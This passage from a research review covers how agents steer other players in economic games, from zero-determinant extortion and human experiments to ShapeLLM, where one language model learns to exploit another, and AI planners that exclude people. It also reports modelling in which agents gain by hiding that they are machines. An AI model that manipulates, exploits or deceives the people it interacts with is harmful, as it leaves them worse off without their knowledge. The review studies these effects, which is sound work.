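The trust game also has unequal roles, but this kind of rescaling would not necessarily help. In a single round, the investor and the trustee can each end with anything from 0 to 60 units, so rescaling by those limits does not change the comparison. It also does not account for the investor's outside option.

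Most of these methods also assume that the agent can see what everyone else earns. This is true in the trust game, where the money is visible, but in other settings an agent may see what people do and not how much they value the result. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learned to predict its own rewards, then applied those predictions to what it saw happen to others to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

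The estimates worked well in two of three games. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents using them produced more than agents that could see the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents that could see the true rewards produced more, but nearly all the extra output went to one agent. One version of the method also counts what others can expect to earn later. Without this, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off, even though apples will soon grow for it.

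Mohamed and colleagues ran all these tests with artificial agents, and in the main experiments every agent was rewarded for the same events. When rewards differ, the estimate reflects what the observer would gain in the other's position, which may be quite different from what the other gains. The estimate is also unreliable for situations the observer has never experienced. An agent trained only as a trustee has never sent money and lost it, so it would be poor at estimating from its own past rewards what that loss means to an investor.

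## Strategies that shape another player's choices

The rewards discussed so far set an agent's aim, but the techniques for influencing another player largely don't depend on that aim. Researchers have used the same techniques to take money from a partner and to bring about an even split.

### Fixing how two payoffs move together

In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known last round. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A strategy here consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

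One player can choose these four numbers so that the two average payoffs obey a linear relation, whatever the other player does. If *X* is that player's average payoff and *Y* the partner's, the relation is

*Y* − *l* = *s*(*X* − *l*)

where *l* is a baseline payoff and the slope *s* is what the partner gains for each extra unit the player gains. Press and Dyson named these zero-determinant strategies after a determinant in their proof that equals zero. Three cases matter most here:

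- An extortionate strategy sets *l* to 1, the payoff from mutual defection, and *s* below 1. With *s* = 1/3, the player gains three units above 1 for every unit the partner gains.
- A generous strategy sets *l* to 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. With *s* = 1/3, whenever cooperation breaks down the player falls three times as far below 3 as the partner does.
- An equal-payoff strategy sets *s* to 1, so that *Y* = *X*. Tit-for-tat is the best-known example.

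Tit-for-tat shows why one player can enforce such a relation alone. It switches from cooperating to defecting after a round in which it got 0 and the partner got 5, and it switches back after a round in which it got 5 and the partner got 0. In all remaining rounds, the payoffs are equal and it repeats its move. The two kinds of switch must alternate, so the 5-point losses and gains cancel out, and the players' totals never differ by more than 5 points.

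The other strategies use the same idea with probabilities. For extortion with *s* = 1/3, the quantity (*X* − 1) − 3(*Y* − 1) must average zero. In a single round, it equals −4 after mutual cooperation, −13 if the player cooperates alone, 7 if the player defects alone and 0 after mutual defection. The player changes its chance of cooperating in proportion to these numbers. If the changes are the numbers divided by 26, for example, the cooperation probabilities are 85%, 50%, 27% and 0%. These changes average out to zero over a long game, so the quantity does too.

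Against an extortioner, the partner earns most by always cooperating. The steeper the demand, the less the partner gets:

| Slope *s* | Extortioner's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal payoffs) | 3 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 1/5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| Approaching 0 | 4.33 | 1 |

Press and Dyson simulated partners who improved their own payoff in small steps against a strategy with a slope of 1/5, and all of them ended up cooperating fully. With a slope of 1/3, such a partner finishes with a payoff of 1.91, which is more than mutual defection would give but much less than an equal share of the payoff from full cooperation. So although the strategy is called "extortion", whether the result counts as exploitation again depends on the baseline.

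### Equality without prediction

An agent rewarded only for equal totals, as FAIR was, could score almost perfectly in this game by playing tit-for-tat, without predicting anything. A trustee has no comparable strategy, because it can't equalize the totals when the investor sends too little. A reward for equality therefore gives an agent a reason to steer the other player in some games but not in others.

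But equal payoffs can be low. If the partner always defects, tit-for-tat soon gives both players 1 per round. *Factors of influence in prisoner's dilemma task*, a review of the medical literature, lists the inability to reverse established mutual defection as one of tit-for-tat's two main weaknesses. A player who wants both sides to earn 3 therefore has a reason to steer the partner towards cooperating.

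A player can also use a slope of 0 to fix the partner's payoff, but not their own, at any value from 1 to 3. For example, cooperating with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after the four outcomes, in the order used above, gives the partner an average payoff of exactly 2. Press and Dyson point out that a player could reward the partner for any behaviour the player likes by switching slowly between such strategies.

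Fair-minded players can also use these strategies to resist extortion. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, describe "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner gets the highest payoff by offering a fair split. The generous strategy with a slope of 1/3 has this property. When it meets an extortioner with the same slope, both players' payoff relations hold, so the extortioner gets 2.5 and the generous player gets 1.5. If the extortioner switched to equal payoffs, both would get 3. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports the same property in PSO Gambler, a strategy found by a machine-learning search.

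The generous player scores 1.5 by holding out, when giving in would have brought 1.91. Holding out makes sense only if the extortioner might relent. Press and Dyson likewise argue that a partner who realises the extortioner can change strategy can treat the demand as an offer in an ultimatum game and refuse it. Refusal achieves nothing, however, against a program that never changes.

Extortioners also do badly against each other, since they end up defecting. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated populations of 100 players who tended to copy successful strategies. Populations that began with extortion moved to generosity.

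### Extortion and generosity against people

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports the 60-round experiment that McAvoy and colleagues later reanalysed. Students played against computer programs, of which there were four: a strong (slope 1/3) and a mild (slope 2/3) version of both an extortionate and a generous strategy. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents and mutual defection 10 cents. The researchers did not tell the students how long the game would last or that their partner was a computer.

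The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory requires, but less than the generous programs did. Strongly extortionate programs earned 19.2 cents per round, mildly extortionate ones 20.8, mildly generous ones 23.5 and strongly generous ones 23.7. A strong extortioner would have earned about 37 cents per round if the students had always cooperated, but they cooperated with extortionate programs only 34.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for generous ones. Excluding the €10 they received for taking part, students earned about 13 cents per round against strong extortion and 28 against strong generosity.

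Hilbe and colleagues interpret the low cooperation as punishment. When people cooperated 10% less with the strong extortioner, it lost 2.9 cents per round and they lost 1.1 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing generosity. More than half of all participants said that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

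Reciprocity is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. People cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program cooperated and 22.0% after it defected. The extortionate programs opened with a defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, so people who merely reciprocated would have cooperated less with them, even without noticing that the overall split was unfair.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) found the opposite in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Their 64 students played 500 rounds against Hilbe and colleagues' strong extortionate or strong generous program, and knew they were playing a computer. The extortionate program earned 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. People cooperated about equally often with both programs (68.4% and 64.5%), but they earned much less against the extortionate one, 1.70 points per round compared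 with 2.75 against the generous one.

The published version, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, added groups that played only 60 rounds or did not know about the computer, for a total of 256 students. The results show which program earned more in each setting:

| Length of game | People knew they faced a computer | People did not know |
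|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No significant difference | Generous |
| 500 rounds | Extortionate | Generous |

The two experiments are therefore compatible. Extortion won only when people had a long time to learn and knew that their partner was a machine. In the 500-round game, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100 among players who knew, and fell among those who did not. In the short game, even players who knew cooperated more with the generous program.

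Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Giving in also earned people more, because holding out would never have changed the program's strategy. Either way, telling people they faced a computer did not protect them from extortion and, in the long game, made it more profitable. Nobody told them the program's strategy, which would have been more useful to know. Wang and colleagues add that people can escape such a strategy only if they can leave the game. An investor in the trust game can do this by sending nothing.

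People also try to extort one another. According to D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, they succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In other games, cooperation broke down. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had the power to have a partner replaced. Those who extorted earned 27.1 cents, while their partners earned 16.1. In groups without an extortioner, both sides earned 22.1 cents.

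### From fixed strategies to shaping a learner

A zero-determinant strategy stays the same while the partner adapts. Opponent shaping trains an agent to influence that adaptation. The first well-known method, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), dates from 2018. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the two players' expected payoffs, which depend on their strategy settings θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating θ₂ as given. A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise

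*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂*V*₂/∂θ₂

The term Δθ₂ is the learning step the agent expects its partner to take next, and η is the size of that step. The agent's strategy, θ₁, determines which changes benefit the partner, so Δθ₂ depends on it. The agent can therefore choose θ₁ partly for its effect on what the partner learns. The fair learner that McAvoy and colleagues studied instead checks a new strategy only against the partner's current one.

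In the earlier game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2. If the partner currently cooperates whatever others do, an ordinary learner gains by defecting. A LOLA agent also takes into account that it can change what the partner learns to do by rewarding cooperation and withholding its own after the partner defects. The formula does not require *V*₁ to be the agent's own money, so a designer could replace it with a measure of fairness.

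Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, review how the methods developed. Two LOLA agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other can arrive at tit-for-tat. But LOLA requires the partner's learning rule, relies on noisy estimates and accounts only for the immediate effect on the partner's learning. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (2022) removed the need for the learning rule. It treats a series of games as one long game, during which the partner keeps learning, and trains the shaper on its total reward over the series. A later method, SHAPER, does this with a single neural network whose memory carries over between games.

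### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted these methods to language models and called the result ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, and each answered with a single token that stood for a move. One copy, an ordinary learner, saw the last round's moves and updated its weights after every 20-round game to increase its reward from that game. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of outcomes so far. It updated only after every five games, and its objective was the total reward from all five. The shaper could therefore do worse in an early game if this changed what the learner did later.

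In these experiments, a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma earned 4 instead of 5. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 each per round. The shaper earned 3.96 out of a maximum of 4, while its partner earned 0.10. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, then reduced it slowly. MAX used a similar strategy in the trust game, with a generous opening and later cuts.

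The shaper's partner did much worse than the victim of a zero-determinant extortioner, who can always secure at least the mutual-defection payoff by defecting. The partner kept cooperating even though defecting would have given it a higher payoff, so it was exploited even by the outside-option standard, if mutual defection is taken as the outside option. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured these payoffs after training had stopped, so the figures don't show how long a partner that was still learning would have kept cooperating.

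The shaper also won almost every round of matching pennies, a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Extra information alone did not explain its advantage. When the researchers gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes in the current game, both still ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

The same training produced cooperation when the game's payoffs or the shaper's reward favoured it. In a stag hunt where joint cooperation gave each player 4 and joint defection gave each 1, two ordinary learners ended up at joint defection in 90% of runs. With a shaper, both players earned about 3.96. In a modified prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the partner's payoffs unchanged. The players then learned to cooperate, and the partner earned 2.86 per round, compared with 1 when neither player was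 a shaper.

Rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs worked less well. Garcia Segura and colleagues report in a footnote that this moved the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. Cooperating raises the sum by 2 whatever the partner does, so the shaper cooperates. The partner earns 4 by defecting against a cooperator but only 3 by cooperating, so it defects, and the total is 4 instead of the possible 6. The shaper might get the partner to cooperate by answering defection with defection, but each defection would lower the shaper's own reward by 2.

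A penalty for inequality would change this. If the reward is the sum of the payoffs minus the gap between them, the shaper scores 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. It then has a reason to stop cooperating with a partner who defects, which gives the partner a reason to cooperate.

All these results come from one small model choosing between two moves. They show that one language model can shape what another learns, but not how well larger models would do it or what would happen if the players could talk.

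### Agents that adapt without retraining

ShapeLLM's partner changed because training updated its weights. A model can also adapt within a game from the moves it has seen so far, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether other players can exploit this kind of adaptation too.

The researchers first trained an agent on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against a wide range of fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's type during a game and respond in the way that earned the highest payoff. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it, which learned to extort the first by pushing it into cooperating on unequal terms. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained their agents against a network with frozen weights whose memory changed during play, though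 that network imitated people instead of maximising its payoff.

When Weis and colleagues trained two such extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating. Agents trained from the start against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners also learned to cooperate. Agents that knew in advance whom they were playing, or trained only against another learner, ended up defecting.

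Selfish agents can thus steer each other to a fair result without any reward for fairness, but only if both are able to steer. A person who plays ten rounds against a frozen agent can't change what it has learned, so their position is closer to the first agent's than to that of either of two equally matched extortioners.

### What a steering player needs to know

Mathematicians often study how to steer a no-regret learner. Regret is how much more a learner would have earned by always playing its best single action against the same moves by the other player. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

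A learner of this kind is hard to extort in the prisoner's dilemma. With the usual payoffs, each time it cooperates it earns at least 1 less than it would have by defecting against the same move. To keep its average regret close to zero, it must eventually defect almost every time. The regret calculation ignores the possibility that cooperating would have brought better treatment later, so a fair partner can't get it to keep cooperating either.

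In other games, the steering player can still gain by committing to a strategy. The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn on average by committing to a fixed mix of actions when the other player responds with its own best reply (ties go in the first player's favour). In the version of chicken that Garcia Segura and colleagues used, each player gets 2 if both swerve and loses 5 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. If one player always goes straight, the other does best by swerving, so the Stackelberg value is 3. The ShapeLLM shaper earned 2.98.

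A player who wanted equal payoffs could also use commitment. If that player goes straight slightly more than one time in seven and swerves otherwise, the other player still does best by always swerving. The average payoffs are then about 2.14 and 1.86, the closest to equality that a fixed mix can achieve. But the player has to know the threshold. If they go straight only one time in ten, the other does better by always going straight, and the payoffs become 0.4 and 2.2. A player unsure of the threshold could go straight one time in five, accepting a slightly larger gap.

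Earlier work showed that a player who knows a no-regret learner's payoffs can, under mild conditions, get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that this is not always possible when the payoffs are unknown. The proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the steering player uses, some no-regret learner can, by not revealing its payoffs, prevent that player from reaching the Stackelberg value in one of the two games.

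The steering player needs only a rough estimate of how the learner responds to each mix of actions, not exact knowledge of the payoffs. If getting this estimate takes a small share of the game, the player can then commit to a mix with a safety margin, as in the one-in-five example. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show that a player can get this information from two kinds of learner that are more predictable: one that has only two actions and always moves towards a higher payoff, and one whose update rule and step sizes the steering player knows.

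Even a player who knows all the payoffs may need more than information to steer others. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies a mediator who sends two investors signals about market conditions and can also pay them. For some target outcomes, the mediator has to keep paying in every round, because neither signals nor payments whose average falls to zero are enough.

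### How closely people match the theory

The students who played 500 rounds against an opponent they knew was a computer behaved most like Press and Dyson's adaptive player, because many gradually learned to accept the extortioner's terms. Even so, they cooperated only about three quarters of the time in the last 100 rounds, and some never became more cooperative. In shorter games, or when people didn't know their partner was a computer, their choices depended much more on what the partner had just done.

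People are not no-regret learners in the mathematical sense. In the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner would gradually stop cooperating with a generous partner, but people cooperated with such a partner more and more. This tendency makes people easier to steer towards a fair result, but a selfish partner can also exploit it.

Money also does not fully describe what people want. Someone who gives up 1.1 cents to cost an extortioner 2.9 is not maximising their earnings, so a steering player who assumes that they are will predict them badly. Dezfouli and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their learner model to people's actual choices. Such a model can capture the combined effects of fairness, habit and mistakes without separating them. In theory, a steering player needs to know roughly how the other person responds, which is what such a model describes. But the theory's guarantees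 apply to very long games, and a ten-round trust game gives an agent little time to learn about one person. The agents in the 2020 study relied instead on data from other people.

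## Agents trained to benefit groups of people

The agents described so far all had earnings of their own, whether or not they were rewarded for them. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also trained agents they call social planners, which have no earnings to increase at anyone's expense. A social planner divides money among people or suggests whom they should deal with, and its reward depends mainly on how well the people do. But a planner rewarded for a group's total earnings, regardless of how they are shared, can have a reason to steer or neglect one person for the benefit of the others.

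### Rewarding a planner for votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early planner that had to win votes. Groups of four played a ten-round public goods game in which the common fund grew by 60% and the planner decided how to divide it. Each round, one player, the head, received 10 coins, and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each, depending on the group.

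The researchers compared it with three fixed rules. A strict egalitarian rule divides the fund evenly. A libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what they contributed, and a liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed.

Suppose the head has 10 coins, the others have 2 each, and everyone contributes everything, so that the fund grows to 25.6 coins. The libertarian rule pays the head 16 and the others 3.2 each. The liberal egalitarian rule pays all four 6.4, because each contributed 100%. This more than triples the poorer players' money, but leaves the head with less than the 10 coins it could have kept by contributing nothing. Without the head's contribution, the fund would be only 9.6 coins, so a planner that needs the poorer players' votes has a reason to keep the head contributing.

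Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human contributions. These simulated players tended to vote for the rule that paid them more relative to their endowment, and the planner learned by competing for their votes. Then 2,508 people played one game under the planner's rule and one under a fixed rule, and voted on which rule to play under again. The planner's rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games, it had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian rule (47.4% of the votes).

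The winning rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returned almost nothing to people who contributed less than about half their coins. The planner had no memory, so it could not reward or punish anyone for earlier rounds. It could steer people only through the rule itself, which gave them a reason to contribute more.

A second planner, trained on simulated players that maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people, paid mostly the three poorer players when endowments were unequal. Real heads, the richer players, soon stopped contributing, so everyone lost money, and 57.2% of people voted for the original planner's rule instead. That rule also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, who were former players with about an hour of training and earned £2 per vote.

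The poorer majority gained most from the planner's rule, partly at the expense of the richer head player. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method can favour a majority over a minority, as other democratic methods can. Participants knew they would vote, but had to work out each rule from experience and did not know whether a person or a program was dividing the fund.

### Sharing out a common pool

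Votes measure what people like, which may differ from what earns them the most. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner rewarded for the total money that people kept. The game reverses the roles of the trust game. The planner sends money to four people, who decide how much to return.

The money comes from a pool that starts at 200 units and can never exceed that amount. If the planner gives person *i* an amount *e*ᵢ and that person returns *c*ᵢ, the person keeps the difference and the pool changes from *R* to

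min(200, *R* − Σ*e*ᵢ + 1.4 Σ*c*ᵢ)

Returned money therefore grows by 40%. The game lasts 40 rounds, though the players do not know this, and it ends early if the pool runs out.

If the planner gives everyone 50 units, the group can refill the pool by returning about 36 each and keeping 14. If one person keeps all 50 while the others return 36 each, the pool falls to 150. If the planner again splits it evenly, everyone gets 12.5 units less in the next round, but the person who returned nothing has already gained 36.

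The researchers tested the planner against three simple rules:

- The equal rule gives everyone a quarter of the pool.
- The proportional rule divides the pool according to what each person returned in the previous round.
- The mixed rule divides half of the pool in each way.

Under the proportional rule, anyone who returns nothing gets nothing in the next round. They then have nothing to return, so they never receive anything again.

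As in the 2020 trust-game study, the researchers trained the planner on simulated people. These were neural networks fitted to human play from 537 games. The researchers then recruited 640 new people in 160 groups, 40 for each rule and 40 for the planner. Inequality is given as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and rises as earnings become less equal.

| Who divided the pool | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Gini coefficient |
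|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 5%, all with four active players | about 0.1 |
| Mixed rule | 30%, all with four active players | about 0.1 |
| Proportional rule | 60%, none with four active players | just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65%, of which 55% had four active players | just over 0.2 |

People earned about 150% more in total with the planner than under the proportional rule, which was the best of the three rules. The equal and mixed rules produced the least inequality only because the pool usually collapsed and nobody earned much. A planner rewarded only for equality would have scored well when the pool collapsed.

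The planner's reward did not include equality, yet among its games that lasted to the end, those with higher total earnings were also more equal. In theory, one person could earn as much from a full pool as four people together, by keeping 29% of it each round. But *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the article, reports simulations in which a lone player usually returned more than the pool needed, while groups of four under the planner returned close to the ideal amount. Including everyone therefore helped to raise the total, at least with players who behave as these did. The two goals still conflicted, since adding a penalty for inequality to the reward made simulated earnings more equal but lowered the total.

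### Short exclusions and generous offers

The planner often gave nothing to people who had returned little. This typically lasted one to five rounds, and then the planner made them a more generous offer. Koster and colleagues think the planner was coaxing people back into the game. They also found that its offers were most closely related to what people returned in the same round, and took this as a sign that generous offers led people to return more. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people can't return more than they receive.

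The exclusions could also have a simpler explanation. Suppose the planner treated each person's habits as fixed. Someone who returns 90% of 50 units adds 63 to the pool, while someone who returns 20% adds only 14. When the pool is low, the planner does better by giving more to the first person. When it is nearly full, any further growth is lost, so the planner loses little by including the second person as well. The planner would then exclude people and later return them to the game without trying to change anyone's behaviour.

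The planner did respond to the size of the pool in this way. In simulations, the researchers gave it false readings of the pool's size. When the reading was 90% too low, it divided the money much as the proportional rule would, and when the reading was too high, it divided the money more equally. Both explanations predict this result. As with FAIR, comparing the planner with an agent trained on people who do not react would help to separate the two explanations. Here, those people would be simulated players who always return the same share of what they get.

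Some steering still seems likely because the planner, like FAIR, had a reward that covered the whole game and trained on simulated people who reacted to earlier rounds.

Excluded people lost their share for a few rounds. With a full pool and an even split, someone who would otherwise have kept 14 units a round would lose about 70 over five rounds without an offer. All the money came from the planner, so nobody could finish with less than nothing, and the outside option is therefore of little use as a baseline here. People on average gained a great deal compared with the equal rule, but someone who would have had the pool to themselves under the proportional rule might have done worse than under that rule.

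Koster and colleagues found that their planners excluded people who kept too much and, unlike a simpler rule they tested later, also excluded people who had just returned a sizable amount. Those who returned it had done what the group needed and still received nothing, so they have a stronger complaint than someone who had kept everything.

### A simpler rule that people preferred

The planner was a neural network whose decisions were hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule combines the equal and proportional ones. The fraction of the pool that it divides equally is

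*w* = (*R*/200)²²

and it divides the rest in proportion to what each person last returned. With a full pool, *w* is 1 and everyone gets 50 units. At 190 units the rule divides about a third of the pool equally, at 180 about a tenth, and at 150 almost nothing. Someone who returned nothing would get only about 4 units from a pool of 180. The researchers chose the exponent of 22 because it produced the highest earnings in simulation. With lower exponents, excluded people came back sooner but received too little to take a useful part in the game.

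In a second experiment, with 40 groups for each method, total earnings did not differ significantly between the simple rule and the planner, but people's earnings were more equal under the simple rule. The researchers then trained a new planner on data from 990 games and compared it with the simple rule, with 80 groups for each. The new planner produced somewhat higher total earnings, but the simple rule again produced less inequality.

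People also liked the simple rule better. After the game, they rated their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. Players under the simple rule were more likely to call the policy fair and easy to understand, to feel that it encouraged people to contribute, and to want to play with it again. Koster and colleagues describe the preference as unequivocal, but they inferred it from differences between groups, since each person rated only the method they had played under.

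The explanations may account for part of the difference. In the first experiment, people received no description of how the planner worked. In the later ones, the researchers told people under the simple rule that it would share money widely when the pool was large and favour those who returned the most when it was small. They deliberately told people under the planner only that it aimed for all players to make as much money as possible. This was slightly misleading, because the planner maximised the group's total earnings, not each person's. People might have rated the planner higher with a fuller explanation, or lower if they had learned that it sometimes excluded people who had returned a lot.

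The results show that a planner of this kind does not need to hide its method. People who knew how the simple rule worked could have exploited it by keeping everything whenever the pool was full, but they earned about as much in total as people who knew only the planner's aim.

Practice did not weaken the planner's effect either. In a fourth experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, half with the new planner and half under the proportional rule. The proportional groups also received an explanation of how much each person could keep without shrinking the pool. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third with the planner and fell under the proportional rule. The planner's results should have worsened if it had relied on a trick that people learn to recognize.

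Some methods may still depend on people's biases. In the review *Deep mechanism design*, many of the same researchers write that such systems may succeed by "exploiting human preferences or biases that promote cooperative behaviors" (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025). One of their examples is a liking for even splits. This need not be exploitation in the sense used here, since people can end up better off. The researchers also warn that participants may learn to manipulate a trained planner.

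### Placing defectors among cooperators

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a planner for groups of 16 people playing a 15-round game on a network. In each round, everyone chose whether to cooperate or defect with all their neighbours at once. Cooperating cost 0.05 units per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.1. The planner handled no money, but after these choices it recommended adding or removing links between people, and the people concerned could accept or refuse.

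Cooperation began at about 70% and ended at very different levels:

| How the network changed | Groups | Cooperation in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| It stayed the same | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| A rule that separated defectors from cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Earlier methods had tried to protect cooperators by isolating defectors. The trained planner almost always recommended adding links between cooperators and removing links between defectors, but at first it also recommended many links between defectors and cooperators. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations to link with a cooperator in each of the first four rounds, and 0.9 in each of the last four. Cooperators ended up at the well-connected centre of the network, while defectors had fewer neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

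The early links alone are not evidence of steering. A link between a cooperator and a defector takes 0.05 units from the cooperator and gives the defector 0.1, so it adds 0.05 to the group's total even if neither person changes their behaviour. A planner that was rewarded only for that total and treated people's choices as fixed would create such links and never remove them. The trained planner recommended removing about half of them, which reduced the group's immediate earnings. This makes sense if it predicted that cooperators with too many defecting neighbours would stop cooperating. However, its reward also included a measure of recommendation quality, which may explain some of the removals.

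Follow-up experiments showed that the choice of links affected how people behaved. Cooperation declined under a planner that made networks about as dense but ignored who had cooperated, and under one that connected people as much as possible. A simple "encouragement" rule based on the trained planner's pattern worked about as well as the planner. It recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% of the time in the last.

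Groups had high earnings and little inequality compared with the other conditions. But the planner's leniency toward defectors came at the expense of cooperators, and defectors' average payoff was always at least as high as cooperators'. Defectors therefore had no immediate financial reason to change. McKee and colleagues suggest that cooperation may have spread because people wanted to be fair or to conform.

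Cooperators could turn down a recommended link to a defector, so people had more control here than in the pool game, where they could not refuse an exclusion. But the right to refuse is less useful to people who don't know why the planner is recommending a link. A cooperator might accept one without realising that it mainly benefits the other person. McKee and colleagues propose that a language model could explain the planner's policy to the group, and that people could be given the option to leave altogether.

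### Nudging a whole population

Unlike a planner, which acts from outside the group, an agent can also take part as one player among many. Two mathematical models show what could happen when such agents try to make a population fairer or more cooperative. The "people" in both models are simulated players who tend to copy whoever is earning more, so the results don't show how real people would respond.

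In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023), simulated people play the ultimatum game. Each person has a share they offer and a minimum share they will accept. Without artificial agents, both drift towards zero. The agents try to raise the offers by being more likely to accept generous ones. They try to raise the minimums by offering each person exactly that minimum, so people who demand more get more.

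The population can end up in one of three states. In the first, people become fairer to everyone. In the second, the nudge fails and offers stay near zero. In the third, people are fair only to the agents. They make moderately generous offers because the agents reward them, but demand even more because the agents will pay it. People then reject each other's offers and make deals only with the agents.

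Suppose one encounter in ten is with an agent, and agents accept an offer of 25% half the time, almost always accept higher offers and almost always refuse lower ones. The model's equations then give offers of about 26% in the successful state, still far from an even split. In the third state, people offer roughly 30% but demand half.

Everyone is much poorer in the third state than if the nudge had failed. After a failed nudge, the person making the offer takes nearly everything, but people take turns in that role and no money is wasted. In the third state, people get nothing from nine encounters out of ten. The population can get stuck there because, once people are already rejecting each other's offers, demanding more loses them nothing with other people and earns them more from the agents. In the model, the population avoids this state if the agents reject offers below about half, though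 the nudge can still fail.

In these results, people do not know they are dealing with machines. Cimpeanu and Stewart also ask when an agent would earn more by revealing that it is one. It always does if people respond by offering more and demanding more, provided that the disclosure also helps the agent judge what they will accept. Otherwise, this depends on how strongly people react and how accurate the agent already is. In a second game, where players repeatedly decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help each other, disclosure usually made it harder to find a strategy that people would accept. An agent that aims at fairness can therefore still have a reason to hide that it is a machine.

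In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) study how many agents to use. They place simple programs, or bots, at random in a network of simulated people who play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Some bots are neutral and give their neighbours nothing, whatever the neighbours do. Others resemble tit-for-tat, rewarding cooperators and giving defectors only the payoff for mutual defection.

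In the main example, each player has four neighbours, and cooperating gives the other player 3.5 times what the cooperator gives up. Cooperation becomes more common than defection once tit-for-tat bots fill about 5% of the positions, or neutral bots about 17%. It peaks when bots fill 40% to 50% of the positions and then declines. A moderate number of bots separates cooperators from defectors who would take advantage of them. Too many bots prevent cooperators from forming clusters and leave defectors with few cooperating people to copy.

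The share of bots that produces the most cooperation may not be the best one for people, and a designer who measured only cooperation would miss the difference. In Fu and colleagues' formula, cooperation is 42% without bots and about 56% when neutral bots fill half of the positions. But people then have an average of two human neighbours instead of four and get nothing from the bots, so they earn about a third less than they would without bots. With the same number of tit-for-tat bots, cooperation reaches about 77% and people earn roughly 80% more than without bots, because a cooperator earns as much from one of these bots as from a cooperating person.

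## Language-model agents told or trained to be fair

A designer who wants a fair agent no longer has to write a reward function, because a language model will take on a fair persona when given a few sentences of instructions. Unlike the trust-game agents, a language model can also talk, so it can steer people by making promises, which it can later break.

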